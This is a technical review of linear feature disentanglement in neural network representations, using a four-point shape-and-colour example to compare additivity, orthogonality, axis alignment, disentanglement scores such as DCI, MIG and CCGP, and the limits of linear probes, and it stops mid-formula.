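# Linear feature disentanglement in neural network representations

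## What it means for features to be linearly disentangled

Linear feature disentanglement is one way a neural network can arrange information in its internal activity. At each layer, the network represents an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, as a list of numbers. This list, called the layer's representation of the input, is a point, or vector, in a space with one axis for each neuron. Inputs differ in properties such as the shape, colour or position of an object. These properties are called factors, latent variables, concepts or attributes. A representation is linearly disentangled when a given change in one factor shifts the vector by the same step, whatever values the other factors have, and the steps for different factors are at least approximately at right angles to one another.

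The goal is older than this geometric description. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) argued for separating as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical. They distinguished this from invariance, a long-standing aim in pattern recognition. A classifier that only names shapes can ignore colour, but if its representation becomes invariant to colour, it keeps no colour information for later tasks. A disentangled representation keeps both factors and stores them separately. Bengio and colleagues left open how to turn this goal into a training criterion, and later geometric definitions of disentanglement differ.

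### Four points in activation space

Two factors with two values each are enough to show where the definitions differ. Suppose a network sees triangles and circles, each either red or blue. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) also uses this example. The network produces four activation vectors, one for each kind of input, averaged over images if there are many of each kind. The shape direction is the triangle vector minus the circle vector at a fixed colour, so one can compute it twice, from the red inputs and from the blue ones. The colour direction is the red vector minus the blue vector at a fixed shape.

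Here are three possible arrangements of the four vectors. The two squares use two neurons. The tetrahedron here uses four, one for each kind of input, although three would be enough.

| Input | Square along the axes | Square rotated by 45° | Tetrahedron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Blue triangle | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Red circle | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
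| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

Researchers usually examine activation vectors with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regression trained on the activations while the network's weights stay frozen. For a binary factor, the probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant, and predicts the factor's value from the sign of the result. A factor is linearly decodable if some linear probe predicts it correctly.

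Both factors are linearly decodable in all three arrangements. On the axis-aligned square, the weights (1, 0) give the shape and (0, 1) the colour. On the rotated square, (1, 1) gives the shape and (−1, 1) the colour. On the tetrahedron, (1, 1, −1, −1) gives +1 for triangles and −1 for circles, and (1, −1, 1, −1) separates red from blue. A linear probe can therefore score perfectly on all three, so a perfect score does not distinguish them.

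### Additivity

A representation is additive if z = u₁(shape) + u₂(colour), where z is the activation vector, u₁ depends only on shape and u₂ only on colour. With four points, this holds exactly when the vectors for the red triangle and blue circle have the same sum as those for the blue triangle and red circle. Both squares meet this condition because each sum is zero. The tetrahedron does not, because its sums are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0).

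In general, the representation is a sum of one vector per factor, a form that Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) state for any number of factors in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. This is a strong restriction. Two factors with 24 values each have 576 combinations, and an additive representation builds all 576 vectors from 48. The individual vectors are not unique, since adding a constant vector to every u₁ and subtracting it from every u₂ leaves every sum unchanged. Differences such as u₁(triangle) − u₁(circle) are unaffected, and centring each factor's vectors on zero removes the ambiguity.

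What stands between the tetrahedron and additivity is an interaction. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, code the two shapes as s = +1 or −1 and the two colours as c = +1 or −1, and write the four vectors as

z = m + s·a + c·b + sc·g

with fixed vectors m, a, b and g. Any four points fit this formula exactly. The representation is additive when the interaction vector g is zero. In the tetrahedron, g is as long as a and b.

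One case can be turned gradually into the other. *From sensory to perceptual manifolds* describes this as a twist in which two parallel edges of the square rotate in opposite directions, moving the points out of their plane along a new axis. Each point's coordinate on that axis is proportional to the product of the two factors, so the points are (s, c, k·sc). At k = 0 they form the square, and at k = 1 they form a regular tetrahedron, the same figure as the four vectors in the table up to position, size and orientation. The cosine of the angle between the red and the blue shape direction is (1 − k²)/(1 + k²). It falls from 1 on the square to 0.6 at k = 0.5 and to 0 on the tetrahedron, where the change from circle to triangle in red inputs is orthogonal to the same change in blue ones.

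The twist also lets a linear probe compute the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two factors, which is whether an input is either a red triangle or a blue circle. No linear probe can do this on an additive representation. It would have to give positive totals to the red triangle and the blue circle and negative totals to the other two inputs, but additivity forces the two pairs to have the same sum. On the tetrahedron, a probe with weights (1, −1, −1, 1) computes the XOR. Fascianelli and colleagues treat the two geometries as suited to different tasks. Scattered points let a linear readout perform many different classifications, while the square lets a readout learned in one condition work in another.

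Recordings from real neurons also show decodability without additivity. Fascianelli and colleagues recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys that had to follow a "stay" or a "shift" rule, with two visual cues for each rule. While the cue was on the screen, a linear decoder could recover the rule from the first monkey's neurons. But when the team trained decoders on some task conditions and tested them on others, the decoders performed well for the cue's shape and at chance for the rule. In the second monkey, decoders generalized across conditions for the rule but not for the shape.

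The gap between linear classifiability and additivity is also wide in artificial examples. Linear classification requires only that each point lie on the correct side of some boundaries, so moving points within their regions can break additivity without causing an error. Uselis and colleagues construct a two-dimensional case in which probes classify every combination perfectly, but the best additive description accounts for only 53% of the variance.

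### Orthogonality

The feature directions in an additive representation don't have to be perpendicular. Adding the second activation to the first in the axis-aligned square changes (s, c) to (s + c, c). The four points become (2, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (−2, −1), the corners of a parallelogram. The shape direction is (1, 0) and the colour direction is (1, 1), so the angle between them is 45°. The representation is still additive, and the weights (1, −1) for shape and (0, 1) for colour still recover both features without error.

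Slanted directions cause a problem if a researcher uses the shape direction itself as the probe, a natural choice for anyone who thinks of it as "the shape axis". The red triangle then gets 2, the blue circle −2, and the blue triangle and the red circle both get 0, so the reading depends on colour as well as shape. Reading a factor and changing it require different vectors unless the directions are orthogonal.

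Any invertible linear map M, such as the shear, preserves additivity, because if z = u₁ + u₂, then Mz = Mu₁ + Mu₂. It also preserves linear decodability, because a probe can include the inverse of M in its weights. It need not preserve right angles. Conversely, any two directions that do not lie on one line become orthogonal after a suitable invertible linear map or, equivalently, under a suitable inner product (the rule that assigns lengths and angles to vectors). For the parallelogram, the inner product x₁y₁ − x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ + 2x₂y₂ makes the shape and colour directions orthogonal.

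Whether features are orthogonal therefore depends on the inner product as well as the activations, and the network's behaviour does not always determine which inner product to use. If the next layer multiplies z by a weight matrix W, then replacing z by Mz and W by WM⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged. One convention is to use the plain dot product of the raw activations. Another is to whiten the activations first, which transforms them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Whitening turns the parallelogram back into a square whatever its slant, as long as the four kinds of input are equally frequent, so orthogonality after whitening is uninformative in this small case. Uselis and colleagues whiten before measuring additivity, which is harmless because a perfectly additive representation remains perfectly additive.

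In practice, orthogonality is a matter of degree. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* (Lindsey and Issa, 2024) simulates pairs of features and measures orthogonality as one minus the squared cosine of the angle between their axes. This score is 1 for perpendicular axes, 0 for identical ones, and 0.5 for the parallelogram. Even a score of 1 does not establish additivity. In the tetrahedron, where the features are not additive, the shape direction averaged over the two colours is still exactly perpendicular to the colour direction averaged over the two shapes.

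### Alignment with single neurons

In the axis-aligned square, the first neuron encodes shape and the second encodes colour. In the rotated square, neither neuron alone determines shape or colour. For example, the first neuron's activity is 0 for both red triangles and blue circles. But the distances and angles among the four points are the same in both squares. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, use this to distinguish geometry from alignment with groups of neurons. Geometry, in their sense, is whatever stays the same after rotating or rescaling the whole set of points, while alignment is a further property that rotation can destroy.

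Axis alignment is the strongest of the four properties. If every coordinate depends on one factor only, the vector splits into one part per factor and the parts are perpendicular, so additivity and orthogonality follow. An additive representation with orthogonal directions makes every factor linearly decodable, provided that the factor moves the vector at all. None of these implications runs backwards:

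| Arrangement | Both factors linearly decodable | Additive | Orthogonal | Axis-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square along the axes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rotated square | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Parallelogram | yes | yes | no | no |
| Tetrahedron | yes | no | on average only | no |

### How usage differs between fields

Much of the machine-learning literature uses "disentangled" only for axis-aligned representations. A common score is 1 when each dimension of the representation predicts a single attribute and 0 when each dimension predicts all attributes equally well. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) applies this score to networks trained on shape and colour tasks. The axis-aligned square would score 1 and the rotated square 0.

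Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, object to scores that assume one neuron per factor, because such scores could miss cases like theirs. Individual neurons in their trained networks responded to both factors, yet linear readouts worked on unseen combinations of factor values. They call a representation abstract if it encodes each factor linearly and the factors approximately orthogonally, and disentangled if it encodes the factors orthogonally, linearly or not. Neither definition requires axis alignment. In their main theorem, however, they use the terms more loosely, calling a representation "abstract" if the factors are linearly decodable and "disentangled" if they are also encoded orthogonally.

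The term "abstract" comes from neuroscience, where it usually refers to generalisation. Ostojic and Fusi call a representation abstract if it enables generalisation with respect to certain variables. Fascianelli and colleagues call a factor abstract when a decoder trained under some conditions works under others. Like Johnston and Fusi (2023) in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, they treat "abstract" as the neuroscience term for what machine learning calls "disentangled". Researchers have since applied the same tests to language models, for instance in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026).

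Yang and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean that the directions of one factor are parallel across the values of the other. They prove that a cosine of 1 between these directions is equivalent to a formal version of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts as directions, so that "king" minus "queen" is parallel to "man" minus "woman". Parallelism is a slightly weaker condition than additivity. If the step from circle to triangle is twice as long for red inputs as for blue ones, the four points form a trapezoid, and the cosine is 1 even though no additive formula fits.

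Higgins and colleagues instead defined disentanglement in 2018 through the symmetries of the world that produces the inputs. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) considers how much of the representation the factors account for, and defines a "linear world model" as a linear function of the factors plus a constant and a small remainder.

In this report, a representation is *linearly disentangled* if it is additive and the directions of different factors are at least approximately orthogonal. Orthogonality is defined by the ordinary dot product unless the text names another inner product. The rotated square meets this definition, but the tetrahedron does not. *Axis-aligned* means the stricter case of one coordinate per factor, and "abstract" appears only where a source uses it.

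### Why researchers want the property

The simplest benefit is that a later layer, or a researcher with a probe, can read out any factor with one weighted sum. Orthogonality keeps the other factors from interfering.

A readout also works on feature combinations it was not trained on. Vafidis and colleagues give the example of a shopper who has learned to tell ripe bananas from unripe ones. If ripeness has its own direction in the brain's representation of food, the same judgement works immediately for mangos. Yang and colleagues quantify this transfer. Suppose a probe is trained to classify shape on red inputs and then tested on blue ones, after centring on the blue average. If the probe's totals for the blue inputs are roughly bell-shaped with spread σ, its error rate is about Φ(−dα/2σ), where d is the distance between the two blue shapes, α is the cosine between the red and blue shape directions,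 and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 4σ, the error is about 2% on the square (α = 1), 12% on the half-twisted square (α = 0.6), and 50%, the same as guessing, on the tetrahedron (α = 0).

The last advantage of an additive representation is that adding a fixed vector can change one feature and leave the other as it was. Adding u₁(circle) − u₁(triangle) turns the vector of a red triangle into that of a red circle, and the same addition works for blue. Johnston and Fusi note its use in generative models, where moving from a known example along a single direction can change, say, its orientation. This fails on the tetrahedron, where the step from red triangle to red circle is (−1, 0, 1, 0). Adding that step to the blue triangle gives (−1, 1, 1, 0), which is not the vector of any of the four inputs. Even in an additive representation, editing one feature can disturb others when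 a network stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition), because the feature directions cannot all be orthogonal.

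## How disentanglement is scored when the factors are known

Researchers usually score disentanglement on images they have rendered themselves, because they then know the value of every factor in every image. The widely used dSprites dataset, for example, consists of simple shapes that vary in position, size and orientation. The score is a single number, normally between 0 and 1, computed from the activation vectors and the matching factor values.

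Most machine-learning scores compare individual coordinates of the representation with individual factors, so their values change when the axes rotate. Scores from neuroscience depend only on distances and angles, which rotation preserves. The two squares and the tetrahedron illustrate this difference. As before, s = ±1 encodes shape and c = ±1 encodes colour, with positive values for triangles and for red. The axis-aligned square has activations (s, c), and the rotated square has activations ((s − c)/√2, (s + c)/√2). All four kinds of input are equally frequent.

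### Scores that match coordinates to factors

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a network that compresses each input into a few coordinates and reconstructs the input from them. The β-VAE adds pressure to keep the coordinates independent, and Higgins and colleagues published a score along with it in 2017. The score uses pairs of images that share the value of one factor, say shape, with all other factors chosen at random. For each coordinate, one averages the absolute difference between the two activations over many pairs. A linear classifier predicts the fixed factor from these averages, and its accuracy is the score. On the axis-aligned square, fixing shape gives (0, 1), because the first activation never changes and the second changes by 2 half of the time. Fixing colour gives (1, 0), so the classifier is always right. On the rotated square, both choices give (0.71, 0.71), so the classifier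 can only guess.

The FactorVAE score replaces the trained classifier with a majority vote. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) describes the steps: draw a batch of inputs that share one factor's value, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation over the whole dataset, and find the coordinate that varies least within the batch. After many batches, each coordinate is assigned the factor that was most often fixed when that coordinate varied least. The score is the share of batches in which the factor assigned to the least variable coordinate is the one that was fixed. With two factors, guessing scores 0.5. The axis-aligned square scores 1. On the rotated square, the two coordinates vary equally in every batch, so the score is 0.5. Neither fixed-factor score detects leakage into additional coordinates. Both stay at 1 when a third activation, s + c, is added to the axis-aligned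 square.

The mutual information gap (MIG) can be computed without holding any factor fixed. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each factor, one computes its mutual information with every coordinate, subtracts the second-highest value from the highest, and divides by the factor's entropy, which is 1 bit for shape. MIG is the average of the results over all factors. *GDLAM* (2026), a paper on action codes for robots, describes a large gap as a sign that one coordinate dominates the encoding of the factor and has no runner-up. On the axis-aligned square, the first activation carries 1 bit about shape and the second carries none, so the gap is 1. On the rotated square, each activation is 0 for half of the inputs, which gives no information about shape, and ±1.41 for the other half, which determines it. Both activations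 carry 0.5 bits, so the gap is 0. In the tetrahedron, all four neurons carry 0.31 bits about each factor, so the gap is again 0.

Separated attribute predictability (SAP) has the same form, with predictive accuracy in place of mutual information. According to *Decafs* (2026), SAP measures how well each coordinate alone predicts a factor, using correlation for continuous factors and a decision tree for discrete ones, and takes the difference between the two highest scores. With correlation, the axis-aligned square scores 1 − 0 = 1 and the rotated square scores 0.71 − 0.71 = 0.

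To compute the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), one correlates every coordinate with every factor, finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total, and averages the absolute correlations of the matched pairs. *Structural Equation-VAE* (2025) uses this procedure under the name "permutation alignment accuracy". The axis-aligned square scores 1, the rotated square 0.71 and the tetrahedron 0.58, so a middling MCC does not indicate partial alignment. MCC is the standard score in research on identifiability, which studies when training is guaranteed to recover the true factors. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 62 papers from that field and the related field of causal representation learning, and found that 25 relied on MCC, nine on the R² of a probe and two on DCI.

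DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three scores that Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, derive from one set of regressions. They train a separate regressor to predict each of the K factors from all N coordinates and record R_ij, the importance of coordinate i for predicting factor j. For a linear regressor on standardised activations, R_ij is the absolute value of the weight. Dividing row i by its sum gives shares P_ij, and the disentanglement of coordinate i is

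D_i = 1 − H(P_i)/log K, where H(P_i) = −Σ_j P_ij log P_ij.

D_i is 1 if the coordinate matters for one factor only and 0 if it matters equally for all. The overall disentanglement score is an average weighted by each coordinate's share of the total importance, so unused coordinates hardly count. Completeness applies the same formula to the columns, with log N in place of log K, and is 1 when only one coordinate matters for the factor. Informativeness is the prediction error, so lower is better. *Structural Equation-VAE* swaps the names "disentanglement" and "completeness".

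On the axis-aligned square, the weights are (1, 0) for shape and (0, 1) for colour. Each row has only one nonzero importance, so its entropy is 0 and disentanglement is 1. On the rotated square, s = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and c = (z₂ − z₁)/√2. All four importances are 0.71, so each row has shares (0.5, 0.5) and entropy log 2, and disentanglement is 1 − log 2/log 2 = 0.

The tetrahedron also scores 0 if the regressor uses the smallest possible weights, (1, 1, −1, −1) for shape and (1, −1, 1, −1) for colour. But its four activations always sum to 1, so other weights predict equally well. For example, the regressor can use (2, 2, 0, 0) for shape and (2, 0, 2, 0) for colour, and subtract 1 from each weighted sum. The second neuron then matters only for shape, the third only for colour, and the fourth for neither. The first neuron still matters for both and has half of the total importance, so disentanglement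 rises to 0.5, even though the activations and the accuracy of the predictions are unchanged.

### Scores that ignore the choice of axes

*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) introduced the parallelism score and gave cross-condition generalization its current name and form. The parallelism score measures whether a factor moves the activations in the same direction in every context, where a context is one setting of all the other factors. For a binary factor, the shift in each context is the mean activation vector at one value minus the mean at the other, and the score is based on the cosine between shifts from different contexts. *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2025) averages this cosine over all pairs of contexts and then over factors.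 Bernardi and colleagues try every pairing of conditions and keep the highest result, because they do not assume in advance which conditions belong together. A score of 1 means the shifts are parallel, and random activations in a large network score about 0.

On the rotated square, the step from circle to triangle is (1.41, 1.41) for both red and blue inputs, so the cosine is 1, as it is on the axis-aligned square. On the tetrahedron, the two steps are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). Their dot product is 0, so the parallelism score is also 0.

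Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) is the accuracy of a linear classifier in contexts held out of its training, averaged over the possible choices of held-out contexts. On the axis-aligned square, a shape classifier trained on red inputs learns the weights (2, 0) and a threshold of 0, and classifies both blue inputs correctly. The rotated square gives the same result with rotated weights. On the tetrahedron, the classifier learns the weights (1, 0, −1, 0), again with a threshold of 0. The blue triangle and the blue circle both have a weighted sum of exactly 0, so noise determines their classification and accuracy is 50%.

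Bernardi and colleagues developed the scores for an experiment in which two monkeys learned which response and which reward went with each of four images. The rules switched between two unmarked contexts. The four images and two contexts gave eight kinds of trial. There are 35 ways to split these into two groups of four, and each split is a candidate factor. After an image appeared, a linear decoder read the context from neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but CCGP for context was at chance. When the monkeys made mistakes, CCGP for context was 7 to 11 percentage points lower in all three recorded brain areas, while ordinary decoding accuracy did not change significantly.

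Another test of the scores used a small network with known factors, trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was above 4. A decoder could read all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two groups of four from the network's last hidden layer almost perfectly, but only the two trained splits had CCGP or parallelism above the level of a random arrangement.

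High CCGP does not imply additivity. Bernardi and colleagues built artificial data with the eight conditions at the corners of a box, a perfectly additive arrangement, and adjusted the side lengths to reproduce the CCGP of the real neurons. A decoder read the 35 splits more accurately, on average, from the real neurons than from any version of the box. The twisted square (s, c, k·sc) shows how CCGP can be high without additivity. A shape classifier trained on red inputs has weights proportional to (1, 0, k), and the blue triangle gets a total of 1 − k². This is positive for every k below 1, so CCGP is perfect over that range when there is no noise, even though the parallelism score has fallen to 0.10 at k = 0.9.

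Additive R² measures additivity directly, and it runs in the opposite direction from a probe, predicting activations from factors. Uselis and colleagues subtract the overall mean z̄ and estimate each factor vector by averaging over all inputs that share the value. For two factors the score is

R² = 1 − Σ‖z − z̄ − u₁ − u₂‖² / Σ‖z − z̄‖².

Both squares score 1. On the tetrahedron, the mean is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), the triangle vector is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼) and the red vector is (¼, −¼, ¼, −¼). Adding the three gives a prediction of (¾, ¼, ¼, −¼) for the red triangle, whose true vector is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error is (¼, −¼, −¼, ¼), which has squared length ¼. The true vector's squared distance from the mean is ¾. Both values are the same for the other three points, so R² = 1 − ¼/¾ = 2/3.

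This score is high for an arrangement with no parallel structure because two of the three dimensions that four points can span are additive by construction. With two factors of 24 values each and one neuron per combination, the same kind of arrangement would score 46/575, or 0.08. Additive R² therefore needs a baseline. Uselis and colleagues first restricted the activations to the directions that probes use, then found scores of 0.4 to 0.6 in pretrained vision models and 0.12 to 0.42 in an untrained one.

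The cosine between the directions of different factors measures orthogonality, which additive R² does not. It is 0 on both squares, and also on the tetrahedron after averaging over contexts. Uselis and colleagues found average cosines across factors of 0.09 to 0.12 in pretrained models and 0.32 in the untrained model.

The table collects the results and adds the parallelogram, with activations (s + c, c).

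| Score | Axis-aligned square | Rotated square | Parallelogram | Tetrahedron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE and FactorVAE scores (chance is 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| MIG | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| SAP | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0 | 0.41 | 0 (smallest weights) |
| Parallelism | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CCGP (chance is 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Additive R² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
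| Cosine between shape and colour directions | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

The rotated square is completely entangled according to DCI and perfectly abstract according to the parallelism score. Both results are correct, because DCI measures whether each neuron encodes one factor, while the parallelism score measures whether each factor has one direction.

The parallelogram also shows that perfect parallelism does not guarantee perfect CCGP, although Bernardi and colleagues observe that high parallelism usually predicts high CCGP. A shape classifier trained on the red points (2, 1) and (0, 1) puts its boundary where the first activation equals 1. The blue triangle, at (0, −1), falls on the wrong side because changing the colour also moves the points along the shape axis. Centring the red and blue inputs separately removes the error.

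### Whether to require axis alignment

The practical argument for giving each factor its own coordinate is that a user can then change one factor at a time. Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, work with biological data in which the factors are measured quantities such as clinical variables. They want a representation in which changing one coordinate changes one quantity. On the rotated square, changing only the first neuron alters both shape and colour.

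Scientists who want to recover the parameters of a physical system have a further reason to use a score that is sensitive to rotation. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues, 2026) counts parameters as disentangled only if each learned coordinate corresponds to one true parameter, though the order and scale may differ. Suppose parameter θ₀ affects only the variable x₀, and θ₁ only x₁. A network that learns ½(θ₀ + θ₁) and ½(θ₀ − θ₁) has lost no information, and its representation is a rotated and rescaled square. But each variable now depends on both learned coordinates, so a causal diagram of the system needs four arrows instead of two. The paper's method penalises arrows during training, and a rotation-invariant score could not be used to check whether it had worked.

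Neuroscientists have less use for the requirement that each neuron respond to a single variable, because brains rarely meet it. Bernardi and colleagues seldom found such neurons, although the population as a whole supported generalization. They point out that rotating the points in activity space doesn't change how well a linear decoder performs. Wang and colleagues likewise count a representation as abstract whether each variable has its own neurons or all neurons help encode nearly all variables.

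Eastwood and Williams concede that if the data depend on a linear combination of factors whose joint distribution is unchanged by rotation, any method can recover the factors only up to an unknown rotation. The disentanglement and completeness scores then depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, and only informativeness remains valid.

The disagreement over axis alignment is mostly about how the representation will be used. A linear readout that receives the whole vector doesn't benefit from axis alignment. It is needed by people who inspect or edit coordinates one at a time, and by models in which each coordinate may influence only a few others. Whether the network itself relies on a direction is a separate question, and answering it requires intervening on the activations.

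### How far the scores agree

Shi (2026) notes in *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* that there is no standard score, even among people who want axis alignment. Sometimes the choice of score makes little difference. Shi added a training constraint to a VAE on dSprites and improved a correlation-based score by 9 to 14%. The FactorVAE score also improved, to 0.891 against 0.847 for the other β-VAE variants. But Joshi and colleagues cite earlier comparisons showing that scores can rank the same methods differently. To find out why, they constructed representations by formula instead of training them, so that any wrong result had to come from the score. They have not yet repeated the tests on trained networks.

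The choice of probe matters even when the score stays the same. Eastwood and Williams rendered 200,000 images of a teapot that varied in two viewing angles and three colour values. They compared principal component analysis (PCA), a VAE, a β-VAE and InfoGAN, a generative network trained to keep some of its inputs recoverable from its images. They computed DCI once with lasso, a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero, and once with random forests, which average many decision trees.

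| Model | Disentanglement, lasso | Disentanglement, forest | Prediction error, lasso | Prediction error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

InfoGAN has the highest disentanglement with either probe, but its lead over the β-VAE is clear with lasso and almost vanishes with forests. InfoGAN also has the lowest prediction error with lasso, but a higher error than both VAEs with forests. A DCI value is therefore hard to interpret unless the regressor is named. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) also objects that scores that need a fitted regression take a lot of computation and do not always match what people see when they vary one coordinate and look at the generated images.

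Correlated factors distort MCC more seriously. Joshi and colleagues show that MCC approaches 1 for a linear mixture as the factors become strongly correlated, and in their experiments it reached 0.97 for a representation that mixed every factor into every coordinate. In the parallelogram, if shape and colour have correlation ρ, the first activation, s + c, has correlation √((1 + ρ)/2) with shape, and the second has correlation 1 with colour. MCC is the average of the two, which rises from 0.85 at ρ = 0 to 0.99 at ρ = 0.9, although the representation has not changed. DCI disentanglement, by contrast, is too low for mixtures, with scores so close to zero that they look like those of representations with no information. For correlated factors, Joshi and colleagues recommend the R² of a linear probe, but that cannot distinguish a mixture from an axis-aligned representation.

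Correlation between factors also makes it unclear what the ideal representation is. Łazęcka and Szczurek compare several requirements on the coordinates and prove that stricter ones reduce how closely the coordinates can match the factors. Suppose two factors have a correlation of 0.8 and a representation contains both exactly. If the coordinates may be as correlated as the factors are, each can match its own factor with correlation 1. If they must be uncorrelated with each other, the best possible value is 0.89. If each must be uncorrelated with the other coordinate's factor, it is 0.6. A method that enforces independent coordinates will therefore score lower on MCC when the factors are correlated, even if it works as intended.

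In Shi's experiments, discrete factors with few values, such as shape and size, tended to merge into one coordinate, while continuous ones such as position could spread over several. MIG can give merged factors a perfect score. Suppose one activation is 2s + c and the other is constant. The first takes a different value for each of the four kinds of input, so it carries one full bit of information about each factor, and the second carries none. MIG is 1, the same as for the axis-aligned square. DCI disentanglement with a linear regressor is only 0.08, because the same coordinate is used to predict both factors.

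Spreading has the opposite effect. An angle is hard to store in one coordinate because 0° and 360° are the same angle, and Eastwood and Williams found that several coordinates together encoded the teapot's rotation in curves resembling sines and cosines. Joshi and colleagues built representations in which each factor had its own group of coordinates and could be fully recovered from that group. MCC was about 0.85 with two coordinates per factor and 0.65 with ten, while DCI disentanglement stayed near 1. When they instead mixed all factors linearly into more and more coordinates, DCI disentanglement rose from 0.42, with one and a half times as many coordinates as factors, to 0.80, with ten times as many. A wide layer can therefore score as more disentangled than a narrow one just because it is wider.

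MCC can also be high when factors are missing. A representation that preserved one factor out of ten and discarded the rest still got an MCC of 1, because the matching covers only the coordinates that exist. The R² of a probe fell in proportion to the number of factors lost, but it can fall too far when some factors are redundant. In an electrical circuit, for example, current and resistance determine the voltage, so a representation without a separate coordinate for voltage has lost no information. Joshi and colleagues found that a probe's R² accounted for redundancy when one factor was a function of a single other factor, but none of the scores did when a factor depended on two others, as voltage does.

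Small samples inflate scores even for random numbers. Joshi and colleagues found that MCC reached 0.83 for representations unrelated to the factors when there were half as many coordinates as samples. They advise against MCC whenever that ratio exceeds about 0.1. But their own approximation for the expected value, √(2 log m / n) for m coordinates and n samples, suggests that the ratio is not the best guide, because the value depends on the number of coordinates only through its logarithm. For a layer with 4,096 activations and 400 inputs, the formula gives about 0.2, although the ratio is above 10. They also recommend computing every score on a random representation with the same numbers of coordinates, factors and samples, and reporting it alongside the original score, which avoids relying on the ratio.

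## Why an accurate linear probe is weak evidence

Researchers often conclude that a network represents a factor as a direction because a linear probe predicts the factor accurately. However, Kutluozen and colleagues show that a linear probe is also accurate on a sufficiently wide network with random weights. A probe can therefore be accurate whether the representation is flat and organised by the factors or strongly curved, with the factors accounting for little of the variance.

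### Earlier controls for probes

In research on language models, the first concern was that the probe itself might be memorising the task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its capacity to memorise. Their control task for part-of-speech tagging randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which the word keeps in every sentence. A probe can do well only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

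On ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings as input. The linear probe was 96.3% accurate on this network and 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer, so by accuracy alone, training had added almost nothing. But selectivity was 20.6 points on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer, which suggests that the probe relied more on word identity in the untrained network.

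Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that control tasks suit properties of single words and are hard to extend to whole sentences. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the premise that a representation cannot encode random labels. This objection is reasonable because a control tag is a function of the word, so a representation that preserves the word's identity also encodes the tag.

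A more recent approach, used in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), repeats the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network. The p-value is (1 + n)/(B + 1), where n is the number of randomised copies, out of B, that score at least as high as the trained network. With 100 randomised copies of the language model BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random ones at any layer. For parts of speech, it could distinguish them only at the middle layers. A third experiment predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. R² (the share of variance that the prediction explains) was about 0.45 using the word embeddings alone and about 0.38 after the embeddings had gone through randomised layers. The trained layers did slightly better than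 the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network.

### Why random features are enough

The success of random networks has a mathematical explanation, which Kutluozen and colleagues take from the theory of random features. Suppose a network computes d features of an input x, each of the form ψ(x; ω) with its own randomly drawn parameters ω. Suppose also that a factor z is a weighted average over all the features that the network could have drawn:

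z(x) = E_ω[β(ω) ψ(x; ω)].

The d features are a random sample from this population. A probe that gives the i-th feature the weight β(ω_i)/d computes the sample mean, and its error shrinks as the sample grows, like that of any sample mean. The mean squared error is at most K²B²/d, where K is the largest absolute value of a feature and B² is the mean of β². For k factors, the total squared error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ once

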